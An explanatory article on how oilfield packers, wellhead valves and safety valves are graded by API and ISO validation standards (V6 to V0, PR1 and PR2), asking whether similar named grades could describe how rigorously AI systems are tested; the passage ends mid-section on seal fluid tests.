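# Graded validation levels in oilfield equipment standards as a model for testing AI systems

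## What is a validation grade?

A validation grade is a named level of testing for a product design. Each grade specifies which tests a specimen of that design must pass, under what conditions, and how much leakage or damage counts as failure. The oil and gas industry uses these grades for equipment that keeps high-pressure fluid inside a well. A manufacturer that sells a packer (a seal that sits deep in the well) as grade V3 is claiming that a packer of that design has held pressure in a laboratory under the conditions that a published standard lists for V3. A buyer who has never dealt with the manufacturer can look up those conditions.

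Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also test their products before release and have to explain to outsiders how hard the tests were. The oilfield scheme applies to seals and valves, and whether AI developers could borrow it depends a good deal on the nature of that equipment.

### The equipment

A well is a drilled hole with a steel lining, the casing. A narrower pipe, the tubing, hangs inside the casing and carries oil or gas up from the rock. The ring-shaped gap between the casing and the tubing is the annulus.

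A packer closes that gap far below the surface. *Completion Systems*, Ruddock's chapter of the *Petroleum Engineering Handbook*, describes how it grips the casing with slips, which are toothed wedges that rest against a sloping cone. When the crew applies force, the cone drives the slips outward until their teeth bite into the casing wall. More force then squeezes a rubbery ring, the packing element, until it fills the space between the packer and the casing. Everything the well produces must then travel up the tubing, and the casing above the packer stays clear of corrosive fluid and high pressure. A bridge plug grips the casing in much the same way but has no passage through it, so it blocks the whole pipe. Crews set one to shut off a lower zone while they test, cement or produce from the section above, according to *Bridge Plug*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, the glossary of the International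 Association of Drilling Contractors.

The wellhead is the permanent equipment at the top of the casing. It holds up the pipes and seals the gaps between them. The christmas tree sits on top of it and is an assembly of valves and fittings that the operator uses to control the flow. The subsurface safety valve is in the tubing, some way below both, in case they fail. In the common type, hydraulic fluid from the surface holds a hinged flap open against a spring. If the fluid loses pressure for any reason, the spring should push the flap's support out of the way and the flap should swing shut. An accident that tears off the wellhead would also cut the hydraulic line, and so close the well.

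These precautions are needed because of the pressures in wells. Ruddock treats a well as low-pressure up to about 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi), which is close to a hundred times the pressure in a car tyre. High-pressure, high-temperature (HPHT) wells can exceed 10,000 psi and 300°F (about 150°C). At the surface, a leak can put flammable fluid into the air beside the people who work there. API's *Specification for Wellhead and Christmas Tree Equipment* (2004), or API 6A, calls a component a "pressure-containing part" if its failure would release the well's fluid to the atmosphere. A leaking packer is less visible. PetroWiki, the online encyclopedia of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, says the packer is usually part of the well's primary barrier, so if it leaks, the outer casing has to hold back pressure that the packer was supposed to keep away from it.

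Repair is expensive because nobody can reach the fault by hand. Special devices can bridge a leaking stretch of tubing from the inside, but Ruddock notes that not much can fix a packer leak short of sending tools down the well. To remove a permanent packer, a crew has to mill it, grinding it away where it sits. If a safety valve fails, the operator has to shut the well and try cleaning the valve or working it back and forth. Sometimes a smaller valve will fit inside the failed one. If not, a rig must pull out the tubing down to the valve, and the well may bring in no money for weeks.

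Those details of valve repair come from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *SCSSV Failures in the US Gulf OCS* (2025), a US government study of surface-controlled subsurface safety valves on the outer continental shelf. Two leaks of well fluid into the sea in 2022 helped prompt the study. The bureau counted 309 failures from 2019 through 2024, against an estimated 3,900 to 4,000 valves in service. US rules count a valve as failed if it fails a leak test, even if it recovers after a chemical soak. When a valve fails to open, the main consequence is lost production, not pollution.

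The study found that seals have failed in a type of safety valve used in many deepwater wells, which uses a charge of nitrogen to balance the pressure of the hydraulic fluid. Manufacturers have since improved the seals, but hundreds of similar valves are still in use in the Gulf, and operators install so few new ones each year that a better design takes years to spread. Unlike a defect in a single unit, a design defect goes into every well that uses the design, and it is cheaper to find it in a laboratory.

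### Checking a design and testing it

Engineers look for such defects on paper, which is called design verification, and by testing a physical object, which is called design validation. IADC Lexicon's *Design Verification* gives as examples a second calculation by a different method, a review of the design documents by people independent of the design work, and a comparison with similar proven designs. IADC Lexicon's *Design Validation* quotes several American Petroleum Institute standards that define validation as proving a design by testing and list prototype tests first among their examples.

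The industry uses "verification" and "validation" loosely. The 2004 edition of API 6A puts procedures for physical tests under the heading "performance verification". Ruddock calls the packer grades levels of "design verification" in one paragraph and "design-validation grades" shortly afterwards. The important difference is whether someone built the equipment and put it under load.

A validation test on a packer is also a type test, in which one or a few specimens represent the whole design. Electropedia's *type test* (2001), from the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as a "conformity test made on one or more items representative of the production". Every unit also undergoes a production test during or after manufacture, which electrical engineers call a routine test, as in Electropedia's *routine test* (1996). A type test can damage or destroy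 the specimen because nobody needs to sell it afterwards, whereas a production test has to leave the product fit for use.

In a mains-powered appliance, for example, the transformer's insulation keeps mains voltage away from the side that a person might touch. The designer first calculates how thick the insulation must be, which is verification. A laboratory then builds a sample and applies a voltage well above anything the insulation should meet in use, which is validation. This is called a type test because the sample represents the design. Every transformer also gets a routine voltage test in the factory. According to e-magnetica, a reference site on magnetic components, the overvoltage in the routine test is typically lower than in the type test. The acceptance criterion, the limit that separates a pass from a fail, is that the insulation must come through the type test undamaged. For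 a packer, the criterion is usually an amount of leakage, and for the strictest grade in the first packer standard it was zero bubbles of gas.

A type test shows that one specimen of a design worked, but the buyer receives a different specimen. The packer standard therefore has a separate set of grades for quality control, running from Q3 up to Q1, and each step up adds inspection during manufacture. These grades are independent of the validation grade, which describes how rigorously the design was tested.

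### Why buyers want named grades

A validation grade saves buyers from having to compare manufacturers' tests themselves, because the comparison has already been made once for everyone. Suppose two manufacturers each offer a packer rated for 10,000 psi. One tested its packer with water pressure at a steady temperature. The other used gas, which escapes through smaller gaps, and pulled on the packer while heating and cooling it. Both can print the same rating in a catalogue. Without a grade, the buyer's engineers would have to get both laboratory reports, work out how the tests compare, and repeat this for every supplier.

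Swell packers show why a common test matters. They seal with rubber that expands as it soaks in well fluid. One standard already covers how to pressure-test them after they have fully expanded. But *Standardized Qualification Process Improves Swell-Packer Performance*, an article in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*, reports that no standard exists for predicting the swelling itself, which determines whether the packer reaches its position in time and when it starts to seal. The article recommends that the industry define one test method, including a check that the results are repeatable. Until then, buyers have little basis for comparing suppliers' own predictions.

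Grades also let buyers avoid paying for tests they don't need. A shallow well at 2,000 psi does not need a packer that has survived the tests for an HPHT well, and the laboratory time for those tests adds to the price. ISO's *Petroleum and natural gas industries* (2001), the first international standard for packers and bridge plugs, says that its lowest grades represent minimum industry practice and are "sufficient for a number of applications", while other wells could justify paying for more. The buyer has to state the chosen grade in the order, along with the pressures, temperatures and fluids that the packer will meet.

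### Where the packer grades came from

The scheme comes from the American Petroleum Institute (API) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). API is the trade association of the US oil and gas industry. It has long published engineering standards, which are voluntary unless an authority makes them binding. ISO is a worldwide federation of national standards bodies. Its technical committees draft each standard, and ISO publishes it if at least 75 percent of the member bodies that vote approve.

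Packer buyers and manufacturers together developed the packer standard ISO 14310, which ISO published in December 2001. API issued the same standard in 2002 as Specification 11D1, so that American and international buyers could specify packers in the same terms. PetroWiki's *Packer standards and classifications* highlights that a manufacturer now had to meet a minimum set of requirements before claiming conformity, which may be the standard's most useful effect.

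The 2001 text had six standard grades, from V6 to V1, and a special grade, V0, in an annex. A lower number means a harder test. ISO's *Petroleum and natural gas industries* (2008), the second edition, listed V0 with the others, making seven, and ISO confirmed that edition as current in 2018. API's *Packers and Bridge Plugs* (2021), the fourth edition of 11D1, has nine because API added two grades for HPHT wells. Since the ISO and API scales are no longer quite the same, a careful buyer names the edition as well as the grade.

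### The terms of AI testing

In machine learning, "validation" usually means scoring a program on data held back from its training, so that its developers can adjust it. This is a step in building the product and is largely unrelated to validation in the oilfield sense.

A *model* is the trained program at the core of an AI product. It is a very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. An *AI system* is what people use, and it includes the model, its instructions, the tools it can operate and the controls around it. The same model can be part of both a homework helper and a program that manages a company's servers. These are different systems, and the same mistake would do very different amounts of harm in each. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction,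 for instance by editing files, running programs and sending messages.

An *evaluation* is a test of a model or system, made up of a set of tasks, the conditions for attempting them and a way of scoring the results. *Elicitation* is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance. They may reword the instructions, supply better tools, allow many attempts or train the model further on that kind of task. Packer testing has no close equivalent, because a pump either brings the test cell to 10,000 psi or it does not. A low score on an AI evaluation may mean that the model lacks an ability, or only that the evaluators did not try hard enough to find it. A *safeguard* is a measure that limits the harm a model can do, such as a filter on its answers, a limit on who may use it or security against theft. An evaluation result can depend heavily on whether the safeguards were on.

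AI developers already have named levels, but these mostly describe what a model can do. Labels that describe how severely somebody tested a system, as a packer grade does for a design, are much harder to find for AI. Could evaluators grade AI tests as the packer standard grades its tests, so that a hospital choosing an AI system would learn as much from a grade as an oil company learns from "V3"? And which features of packers, wellheads and valves make grading work for them? A laboratory can set and measure pressure, temperature and load, and a rubber seal does not hold any better because it is in a laboratory. It is not obvious that AI has a counterpart to either of these features.

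## How do the packer grades V6 to V0 work?

To test a packer, a laboratory needs a length of casing, a way to heat it, pumps, and a machine that can push and pull on the packer. Technicians set the packer inside the casing as a crew would in a well. They then raise the pressure on one side and measure any leakage to the other. The packer standard specifies the conditions of this test for every grade except the lowest.

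The figures below come from PetroWiki's summary of the first edition. Later editions kept the basic scheme. In API's 2021 edition, grades V5 to V0 consist of a liquid or gas test, with or without axial load and temperature cycling.

### The liquid tests

V6 is the lowest grade, and the manufacturer chooses the test. PetroWiki describes it as a grade for products that do not meet the criteria of V5 or above. A V6 packer may have been through a demanding test or a very easy one, so a buyer has to read the manufacturer's report to find out which.

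V5 is the lowest grade with a prescribed test. A manufacturer rates each packer for a range of casing bores, and technicians must test it in the widest. There the packing element has to expand the most and bridge the widest gap between the packer's metal body and the casing, where high pressure can squeeze the rubber out of place (called extrusion). The test must be run at the highest temperature the manufacturer recommends for the packer, because hot rubber is softer and extrudes more easily. The technicians must also set the packer with the smallest force or pressure the manufacturer specifies, because using more might produce a better seal than a crew would get by following the instructions.

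They then pump in water or hydraulic oil until the packer is holding its maximum rated differential pressure, which is the difference between the pressures above and below it. A packer with 12,000 psi below and 4,000 psi above is holding 8,000 psi. V5 requires two pressure reversals, so the technicians might load the packer from below, then from above, then from below again. Each reversal pushes the packer the other way against its slips and may shift the parts a little, so a seal that held the first time might not hold the next. Each hold lasts at least 15 minutes. If the packer is a retrievable model, the technicians must finally remove it by its normal procedure, because a packer that jammed in a well would have to be milled out, which the buyer chose a retrievable model to avoid.

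V4 adds axial load, which is a push or pull along the length of the well. Most of it comes from the steel tubing, which expands as it warms. If 10,000 feet of tubing warmed by 100°F, it would grow by about seven feet if it were free to move. If the packer holds the bottom end and the wellhead holds the top, the tubing pushes down on the packer instead. When the operator pumps cold fluid down the well, the tubing tries to shrink and pulls the packer upwards. For V4, the packer must hold differential pressure while the machine compresses and stretches it, in the combinations the manufacturer advertises.

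V3 adds a temperature cycle. The technicians start at the maximum temperature, as for V4. They let the test cell cool to the lowest temperature in the packer's working range and repeat the pressure test, then reheat the cell and test once more. Rubber shrinks much more than steel as it cools, so an element that pressed firmly against the casing at 350°F may press less firmly at 200°F. The last test shows whether the seal recovers. A packer in a well goes through a similar cycle when the operator stops production for a while or injects cold water.

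The standard distinguishes the range of temperatures in which a packer may work from how much the temperature may change once the packer is in place. In an example from API's 2021 edition, a design might work in wells from 100°F to 400°F but tolerate a change of only 150°F in any one of them.

### The gas tests

V2 repeats the V4 test with air or nitrogen in place of the liquid. Because gas is harder to contain, the standard allows up to 20 cubic centimetres, about four teaspoons, to leak past the packer during the hold. The leak rate must not increase during that time.

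The limit on the leak rate partly makes up for the short test. A packer that leaks 20 cubic centimetres in 15 minutes would leak just under two litres a day at that rate, which may be tolerable in some wells. But if the leak is growing, the seal may be failing, and the total after 15 minutes is a poor guide to the total after a year. Even with this limit, a steady leak over 15 minutes is weak evidence about a packer that may stay in a well for decades.

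V1 repeats the V3 test with gas, including the temperature cycle, and uses the same leak limits as V2. V0 has the same conditions as V1, so it puts no extra strain on the packer, but it allows no gas leak during the hold. Test laboratories often check for leaks by piping any escaping gas through water and watching for bubbles. Core Lab's *Ultra-High Pressure High Temperature (UHPHT)*, a description of one company's test facility, defines V0 as V1 with a "zero bubble" criterion. If one packer leaks five cubic centimetres and another leaks nothing in the same gas test, the first earns V1 and the second can earn V0.

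| Grade | Test fluid | Axial load | Temperature cycle | Gas leak allowed per hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V6 | Manufacturer decides | Manufacturer decides | Manufacturer decides | Manufacturer decides |
| V5 | Water or hydraulic oil | No | No | Does not apply |
| V4 | Water or hydraulic oil | Yes | No | Does not apply |
| V3 | Water or hydraulic oil | Yes | Yes | Does not apply |
| V2 | Air or nitrogen | Yes | No | 20 cm³, at a rate that does not rise |
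| V1 | Air or nitrogen | Yes | Yes | 20 cm³, at a rate that does not rise |
| V0 | Air or nitrogen | Yes | Yes | None |

None of these grades specifies a test pressure. The manufacturer chooses the pressure rating, and technicians test the packer at that rating. A V5 packer rated for 10,000 psi can therefore withstand more pressure than a V0 packer rated for 5,000 psi. The grade describes the kind of test, so the buyer also needs the rating to know how much pressure the packer can hold.

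### The rated performance envelope

For grades V4 to V0, the rating has to cover pressure and axial load together. Manufacturers draw a graph called the rated performance envelope, with pressure on one axis and axial load on the other, and the permitted combinations are those inside the outline.

Suppose a hypothetical packer can carry an axial load of up to 100,000 pounds-force (lbf) when the pressure across it is anywhere from 0 to 5,000 psi. Above 5,000 psi, the limit falls in a straight line to 40,000 lbf at 10,000 psi, the packer's maximum rated pressure. The outline therefore has corners at 100,000 lbf and 0 psi, at 100,000 lbf and 5,000 psi, and at 40,000 lbf and 10,000 psi.

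An operator expects a load of 80,000 lbf at 8,000 psi. Both numbers look safe, since the packer can carry up to 100,000 lbf and hold up to 10,000 psi. But between the last two corners the limit drops by 60,000 lbf over 5,000 psi, or 12 lbf for every psi. At 8,000 psi, which is 3,000 psi past the bend, the limit is

100,000 − (12 × 3,000) = 64,000 lbf.

The expected load is 16,000 lbf over the limit. The operator could choose a stronger packer, reduce the load, or keep the pressure below about 6,670 psi, where the packer can still carry 80,000 lbf.

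The limit falls because pressure also loads the packer. A pressure of 10,000 psi acting on 20 square inches produces a force of 200,000 lbf, which the slips and the packer's body have to carry along with the load from the tubing. If a catalogue listed only the two maximum values, readers could wrongly conclude that the packer can take both at once.

Real envelopes are more complicated, because a packer may be stronger in one direction than in the other. Doane, Deng and colleagues (2013), in *Permanent production packer pushes limits of ultra-HPHT wells*, describe how engineers at the oilfield services company Baker Hughes tested one of the company's own packers. They used what they call a modified V3 test, with water at 470°F, and loaded the packer at five points on its envelope:

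| Pressure across the packer | Axial load |
|---|---|
| 20,000 psi from below | 150,000 lbf of tension |
| None | 300,000 lbf of tension |
| 17,000 psi from above | 175,000 lbf of tension |
| 17,000 psi from above | 300,000 lbf of compression |
| 20,000 psi from below | 300,000 lbf of compression |

This packer is rated for 300,000 lbf of compression at full pressure from either side. It is also rated for 300,000 lbf of tension with no pressure, but only 150,000 lbf with 20,000 psi below it. At that pressure, a load of 200,000 lbf would be acceptable only if the tubing were pushing on the packer rather than pulling.

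At the fourth point, the engineers also cooled the packer to 300°F and heated it again. It did not leak at any point. When they cut the casing open afterwards, they found no visible extrusion of the seal and no damage to the slips.

Five points are enough to support a rating for the whole area because the stress in a steel part rises in proportion to the load until the part starts to deform permanently. If the part survives the worst combinations at the corners, engineers can be fairly confident that it will survive the milder ones in between. Rubber behaves less predictably, so the test has to repeat the pressure holds at different temperatures.

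Users can also make mistakes when they compare their own loads with the envelope. The force they calculate from a given pressure depends on which diameter they use to work out the area. An annex to API's 2021 edition plots a packer's envelope for three different seal diameters. It also plots an envelope based on the tubing's inside diameter against an operating load based on the outside diameter. For tubing with a 3.5-inch outside diameter and a 3-inch inside diameter, the two areas differ by about 2.6 square inches, which changes the force at 10,000 psi by roughly 25,000 lbf. In the invented example, where the limit at that pressure is 40,000 lbf, this difference could easily decide whether a load falls inside the envelope.

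### The casing in the test

Doane and colleagues found that casing straight from the mill can be harder on a packer than casing machined to the widest bore that the rating allows, which most manufacturers use for testing. Machining makes the casing smooth and almost perfectly round. Mill casing is slightly oval, its wall varies in thickness, and it may have rusted and become pitted in a stockyard. In tests at Baker Hughes, packers of certain designs with ISO 14310 ratings held high pressure in machined casing but gave inconsistent results in casing straight from the mill.

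The engineers therefore tested their new packer in casing that the customer supplied, as well as in machined casing. The bore of the customer's casing varied by 0.050 inches, of which 0.020 came from the bore being off-centre and 0.030 from lobes, which are shallow bulges in its outline. Even this small variation matters, because the ring of metal that keeps the rubber from extruding has to follow the wall all the way round. The company was selling a product for this problem, so it had a reason to publicise the problem. It was also reporting a weakness in packers that had passed the standard test.

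A manufacturer can test a packer in rough casing as well as smooth casing, but the grade cannot show this. A packer that passed V3 in both has the same label as one that passed only in smooth casing.

### Does a higher grade cover every lower one?

According to PetroWiki, a packer that qualifies for one grade may also be deemed suitable for every grade below it; a V4 packer, for example, also meets the requirements of V5 and V6. Manufacturers can therefore test a design once at a high grade and sell it to buyers who ask for a lower one.

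The example works because the V4 test includes everything in the V5 test and adds axial load. The V3 test includes everything in V4, but the V2 test does not include everything in V3. V2 uses gas instead of liquid and omits V3's temperature cycle, so a packer could pass either test and fail the other.

Suppose a buyer needs a packer for a well that takes cold seawater for a few weeks at a time and is hot in between. The buyer orders V3 because of the temperature changes, but a supplier offers a V2 packer, which has a higher grade. The V2 packer could be the worse choice for this well because, although it held nitrogen at its maximum temperature, nobody has tested whether it still seals after cooling down.

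V2 and V3 are the only pair of grades in which neither covers the other. Both cover V4. V1 combines gas with a temperature cycle, so it covers both V2 and V3, and V0 covers V1.

V1 tests the packer with gas instead of liquid, though, so it covers V3 only if gas is always at least as hard to hold as liquid. This is a reasonable assumption about leaks, since a gap that stops nitrogen will normally stop water. But unlike V4's coverage of V5, V1's coverage of V3 does not follow from the test procedure alone. The assumption also concerns only whether a fluid can get through a gap. Air and nitrogen are chemically mild compared with the fluids in many wells, and the standard deals with the choice of materials for those fluids separately.

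A packer that passes V2 and V3 separately has not met V1 either. In the Baker Hughes test, the engineers put the packer through the temperature cycle with water. They also ran nitrogen tests at two of the five load points, both at 470°F, but Doane and colleagues describe no gas test after the packer had cooled. A seal that has shrunk a little might still hold water but leak nitrogen, which the V1 test would detect.

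A single scale has the advantage of simplicity, and both ISO and API describe the tests as increasing in complexity and severity as the number falls. If gas is usually a more demanding test than a temperature cycle, ranking V2 above V3 is right on average. But that average is of little use to a buyer whose well gets cold. A buyer who is offered V2 in place of V3 should consult the "Design Validation Grade Hierarchy" table in API's 2021 edition, and then ask whether anyone has tested the packer through a temperature cycle.

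### The grades for high pressure and high temperature

The 2021 edition added two grades for HPHT wells, V3-H and V0-H. Doane and colleagues note that by 2013 the industry tended to reserve the term HPHT for about 450°F and 20,000 psi, twice the pressure at which it once began to apply.

Judging by their names, V3-H builds on the liquid test of V3 and V0-H on the gas test of V0. API divides the testing for both into three phases:

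| Phase | Casing bore | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Widest | Maximum |
| 2 | Widest | Minimum |
| 3 | Narrowest | Maximum |

The first phase resembles the starting conditions of the ordinary grades, in which soft rubber has to bridge a wide gap. In the second phase, the gap is just as wide, but the rubber is cold and therefore stiffer, so it may not fill the gap properly.

The third phase covers a problem that the ordinary grades, as PetroWiki summarises them, do not address. Manufacturers make casing to a fixed outside diameter, so heavier pipe has a thicker wall and a narrower bore. The Baker Hughes packer, for example, was for casing with an outside diameter of 6.625 inches, weighing 58.8 to 60.8 pounds per foot. The packing element has the least room in the heaviest casing for which the packer is rated. It also expands with heat, so it probably presses harder on both the casing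 and the packer's body. A design that fills wide gaps well could be too bulky for narrow ones.

API's phases cover three of the four combinations of two bores and two temperatures, leaving out the narrowest bore at the minimum temperature. That combination is presumably the easiest, since the rubber doesn't have to fill a wide gap or withstand much heat.

The HPHT grades make the ranking harder to interpret. V2 ranks above V3-H by number alone, but V3-H includes a test in the narrowest casing, while PetroWiki's summary of V2 mentions only the widest. If that summary still holds for the current V2, a buyer would have to weigh V2's gas test against V3-H's wider range of casing widths and temperatures.

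### Old and new grades

The requirements for a grade also depend on the edition of the standard. In 2021 API moved requirements from the HPHT annex into the main text and added requirements for validating low-temperature ratings and for the contents of test reports. A packer tested before these changes might have met fewer requirements than the new edition sets for the same grade.

A 2022 addendum dealt with this by separating new grades, whose names end in "-R", from the older ones, which it treats as legacy grades. This raised the number of grades from nine to 16. The longer list is less convenient, but buyers can now tell from the label whether a packer has a new grade or a legacy one. Without the suffix, they would need to find out when the packer was tested and which edition the laboratory used.

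Keeping the legacy grades lets buyers decide whether an older test is good enough for their wells. The alternative was to make manufacturers retest every existing design, which would be expensive and might not find anything wrong.

Buyers do not always have that freedom with equipment that has no record of conforming to the standard. Companies asked BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator, whether they could keep using packers made before its rule on API 11D1 took effect. BSEE replied that every packer or bridge plug that serves as a qualified mechanical barrier must conform to the standard, including equipment already in stock. Packers that do not serve as barriers, such as some below the main production packer, do not have to conform.

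API licenses manufacturers to put its monogram on their products. It applied the 2021 edition to this programme from September 1, 2022, 18 months after publication, and changed the licensing arrangements for HPHT equipment in 2023. A buyer of an HPHT packer therefore has reason to check the date and scope of the manufacturer's licence as well as the grade.

API's fourth edition, published in March 2021, still appears to be the latest. One standards catalogue lists it as current, with corrections from October 2024. API generally reviews its standards at least every five years and can extend that period once, by up to two years. The fourth edition's review therefore fell due in March 2026, or falls due by March 2028 if API uses the full extension.

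## How are wellhead and safety valves graded?

A packer is graded on how rigorously its design was tested and how closely the factory inspects each unit. A wellhead valve has more labels under API 6A: a pressure rating, a temperature class, a material class, a product specification level (PSL) and a performance requirement level (PR). For example, a buyer might order a 10,000 psi gate valve with temperature class U, material class EE, PSL 3 and PR2.

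A gate valve shuts off flow with a flat slab of metal, the gate, which slides across the bore and seals against a ring called the seat. A rod called the stem moves the gate. The stem passes through the bonnet, the cover on the valve's body, so the valve also needs seals around the stem and under the bonnet. A leak past the seat stays inside the pipe, while a leak past the stem or bonnet escapes into the air.

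### What each label covers

The 2004 edition of API 6A permits only six pressure ratings for wellhead equipment, from 2,000 to 20,000 psi, so a buyer never has to compare a 9,500 psi valve with a 10,200 psi one. Packer manufacturers, by contrast, choose their own pressure ratings.

The lower limit of a temperature class is the coldest air around the equipment, and the upper limit is the hottest fluid that touches it. Class U runs from 0°F to 250°F, and class K runs from −75°F to 180°F. The letters are not a ranking, since a class K valve may be the wrong choice for a hot well and a class U valve for an Arctic one.

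Material classes run from AA, which allows ordinary carbon steel throughout, to HH, which requires corrosion-resistant alloys. The classes from DD upwards are for "sour" wells, where the fluid contains hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas that can make steel crack. In class EE, the valve body may be carbon steel, but the stem and the parts that control the pressure, such as the gate, must be at least stainless steel.

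The product specification level (PSL) covers manufacturing quality, including the materials and the inspection of each unit. The standard had five levels in 2004, and the current edition, API's *Specification for Wellhead and Tree Equipment*, has four.

The PR level describes how hard the design test was, and in the 2004 text it is independent of the PSL. Before the design test, the specimen only has to pass the factory pressure test for PSL 1, the lowest level. A PSL 4, PR1 valve could therefore be very well made but have a lightly tested design, and better inspection would not reveal a fault in that design because every part would match the drawings. A PSL 1, PR2 valve could be of ordinary quality but have a heavily tested design.

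The temperature class does affect the test. Technicians test a PR2 valve at the temperature limits of its class, so the cold part of the test is at 35°F for a class V valve and at −75°F for a class K valve, though both are graded PR2.

### From three cycles to 160

API put the design tests in an annex to the 2004 edition, for use when the manufacturer or the buyer asked for them. Valves that operate as safety valves had to meet PR2. For gate valves, the two levels compare as follows:

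| Test | PR1 | PR2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and closing under full pressure, room temperature | 3 cycles | 160 cycles |
| Opening and closing with gas, at the highest and lowest temperatures | Objective evidence | 20 cycles at each |
| Seat at 5–10% of rated pressure, room temperature | Objective evidence | 1-hour hold |
| Seat at 5–10% of rated pressure, highest and lowest temperatures | Objective evidence | 1-hour hold at each |
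| Pressure and temperature cycle | Objective evidence | Full cycle |
| Effect of well fluids on the seals | Objective evidence | 160-hour exposure |
| Force needed to work the valve | Measured | Measured |

For each opening cycle, the technicians put the full rated pressure on one side of the closed gate and almost none on the other. They open the valve against that difference, close it again, and release the pressure from the downstream side. This is hard on the valve because the pressure pushes the gate against the seat as the gate slides across it.

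A PR1 valve does this three times. The technicians also pressurise the body for three minutes, release the pressure, and pressurise it again for 15 minutes, then do the same with the seat. For a valve that works in one direction, the holds total 36 minutes, all at room temperature.

Technicians open and close a PR2 valve 160 times at room temperature. They then heat it to the top of its temperature range and open and close it another 20 times with gas inside. While the valve is still hot, they hold full pressure in the body, full pressure against the closed gate, and low pressure against the gate, each for an hour. They repeat the 20 cycles and the three pressure holds at the bottom of the temperature range.

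The technicians then run the pressure and temperature cycle with the gate partly open, so that the pressure reaches the body, bonnet and stem seals. They pressurise the valve at room temperature, heat it to its maximum temperature and cool it to its minimum, holding full pressure for an hour at each extreme. They keep at least half the test pressure on the seals throughout. They then release the pressure and bring the valve to both extremes again, this time applying pressure only after it has reached each temperature.

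A seal might pass one half of this cycle and fail the other. In the first half, pressure helps keep the seal in place as it shrinks. In the second half, the seal shrinks with no pressure on it and then has to hold against full pressure.

After more pressure holds at room temperature, the technicians measure the operating force again. By then the valve has opened and closed 200 times and been held under pressure for more than 13 hours.

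### How much may leak?

API's 2004 limits for gas tests at room temperature depend on where the gas escapes. A gate valve may leak 30 cubic centimetres an hour past the gate for each inch of bore, so a three-inch valve may leak 90. The limit is 60 cubic centimetres an hour for the stem seal and 20 for the bonnet seal, which has no moving parts.

At the highest and lowest temperatures, the technicians only have to watch the pressure gauge. The valve passes if the pressure changes by less than 5 percent or 500 psi, whichever is smaller. This limit is much looser than the one at room temperature. If the valve and its pipework hold one litre of nitrogen at 5,000 psi, a 5 percent fall means several litres of gas, measured at atmospheric pressure, have escaped. At room temperature, the same valve would be allowed to lose less than a tenth of a litre in an hour. The later seat test at room temperature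 would catch lasting damage, but a seat that leaked only when hot might pass.

Laboratories can measure more finely than this. *Performance Verification Testing of Valves and Components*, from Southwest Research Institute, a nonprofit laboratory in Texas, describes an automated PR2 facility there that electronically detects leaks across the gate and seat. If the leak is too large and the seal seems to have seated badly, a computer opens and closes the valve several times and restarts the test. If the leak persists, the computer stops the test. API's 2004 rules limit such retries. A seal that has to be re-energised, or pressed back into contact, must go through the test again unless the product's operating procedures call for that step.

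### What counts as objective evidence?

In five of the table's seven rows, a PR1 supplier can offer "objective evidence" in place of the PR2 test. API defines this as documented field experience, test data, technical publications, finite element analysis or calculations that verify the performance. Finite element analysis uses a computer to divide a part into many small pieces and calculate the stress in each. A supplier can therefore sell a PR1 valve without anyone having heated or cooled a specimen.

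A valve design can qualify for PR1 through a record of field service or a set of calculations. Several hundred valves that have worked for 15 years in a hot oilfield are probably better evidence than 20 cycles in a heated chamber, while calculations are only design verification. The label is PR1 in either case, so the buyer has to ask for the file, as with a V6 packer.

PR2 also relies on objective evidence for some equipment. For a casing-head housing, the part of the wellhead that sits on top of the outermost casing, both PR1 and PR2 accept the pressure test that every unit gets in the factory and objective evidence about temperature cycles. PR2 adds tests only for the screws and pins that pass through the wall. API may have asked for so little because the housing has no gate to wear out. A housing and a valve that are both marked PR2 may therefore have gone through different tests.

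API has since removed the lighter option, PR1, from the design validation annex, according to its summary of the 2018 edition. By then, many customers may already have stopped accepting PR1. *The Many Layers of Valve Qualification* (Kunkel, 2017) reports a talk by Alberto Daglio, an engineer at the valve manufacturer Cameron, who said PR2 had historically been API's most demanding qualification programme for equipment outside the subsea market. Daglio said PR2 approval was sometimes the only way to sell a valve to an end user.

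The 2018 edition also sets a minimum PSL for each combination of pressure rating and material class, so a buyer can no longer pair a severe rating with the lowest manufacturing quality. API has amended this edition several times, most recently in a 2024 addendum. ISO (2022) applies the same edition internationally, with some exceptions.

### Why test a strong seal at low pressure?

After a valve has held its full rated pressure for an hour, PR2 requires three holds on the seat at 5 to 10 percent of that pressure. For a 10,000 psi valve, that is 500 to 1,000 psi.

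The 2004 edition gives no reason, but a likely one is that many gate valves seal by using the well's own pressure to push the gate against the seat. A three-inch bore has an area of about seven square inches, so 10,000 psi pushes the gate with roughly 70,000 lbf, while 500 psi pushes it with only about 3,500 lbf. If the 160 cycles have left a shallow scratch on the seat, the larger force may press the metal together tightly enough to close the scratch, but the smaller force may not.

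Many rubber seals also rely on pressure to squeeze the rubber into the gap it has to block. At low pressure, the rubber has to fill the gap mostly through its own springiness, and it is less springy when cold.

Low pressure also drives less gas through any gap that remains, so some valves will leak less at 500 psi than at 10,000. Whether a particular valve leaks more or less at low pressure depends on its design and how worn its surfaces are, and a laboratory that tested only at full pressure would not find out. Low-pressure leakage matters more as a well ages, because reservoir pressure usually falls as the operator empties the reservoir, while the valve continues to wear.

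A PR2 pass for a gate valve covers both ends of its pressure and temperature ranges, and a better result at one end does not make up for a leak at the other. Both ends matter because severity does not simply rise with pressure or temperature. Heat softens rubber, for example, while cold stiffens it.

### A week in a standard fluid

A PR2 pressure test can use nitrogen as the gas, but well fluids can make a seal swell, harden or crack, so API has a separate test for these effects. It lasts at least 160 hours.

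A laboratory can test seal material in either of two ways. In the immersion test, technicians put a sample of the material in a liquid such as diesel or kerosene, add some water, and fill the rest of the vessel with a gas mixture. They keep the sample at the seal's maximum temperature and about 1,000 psi, then compare its physical properties before and after. The manufacturer must document the criteria for a pass, but API does not set the figures.

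In the fixture test, the seal sits in a metal holder with the same gaps as the real product, under its full rated pressure. After 160 hours, technicians let the seal cool and release the pressure. They check whether it still holds gas for an hour at room temperature and another hour at its minimum temperature. API's limits for this test include a leak rate below 20 cubic centimetres an hour.

The fixture test is closer to what a seal does in a well, and its result takes priority. A material that fails immersion is still acceptable if it passes the fixture test, and any material that fails the fixture test is unacceptable. But a material that passes immersion does not need the fixture test, so a manufacturer can qualify it without testing it in a realistic gap.

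The gas mixture depends on the valve's material class:

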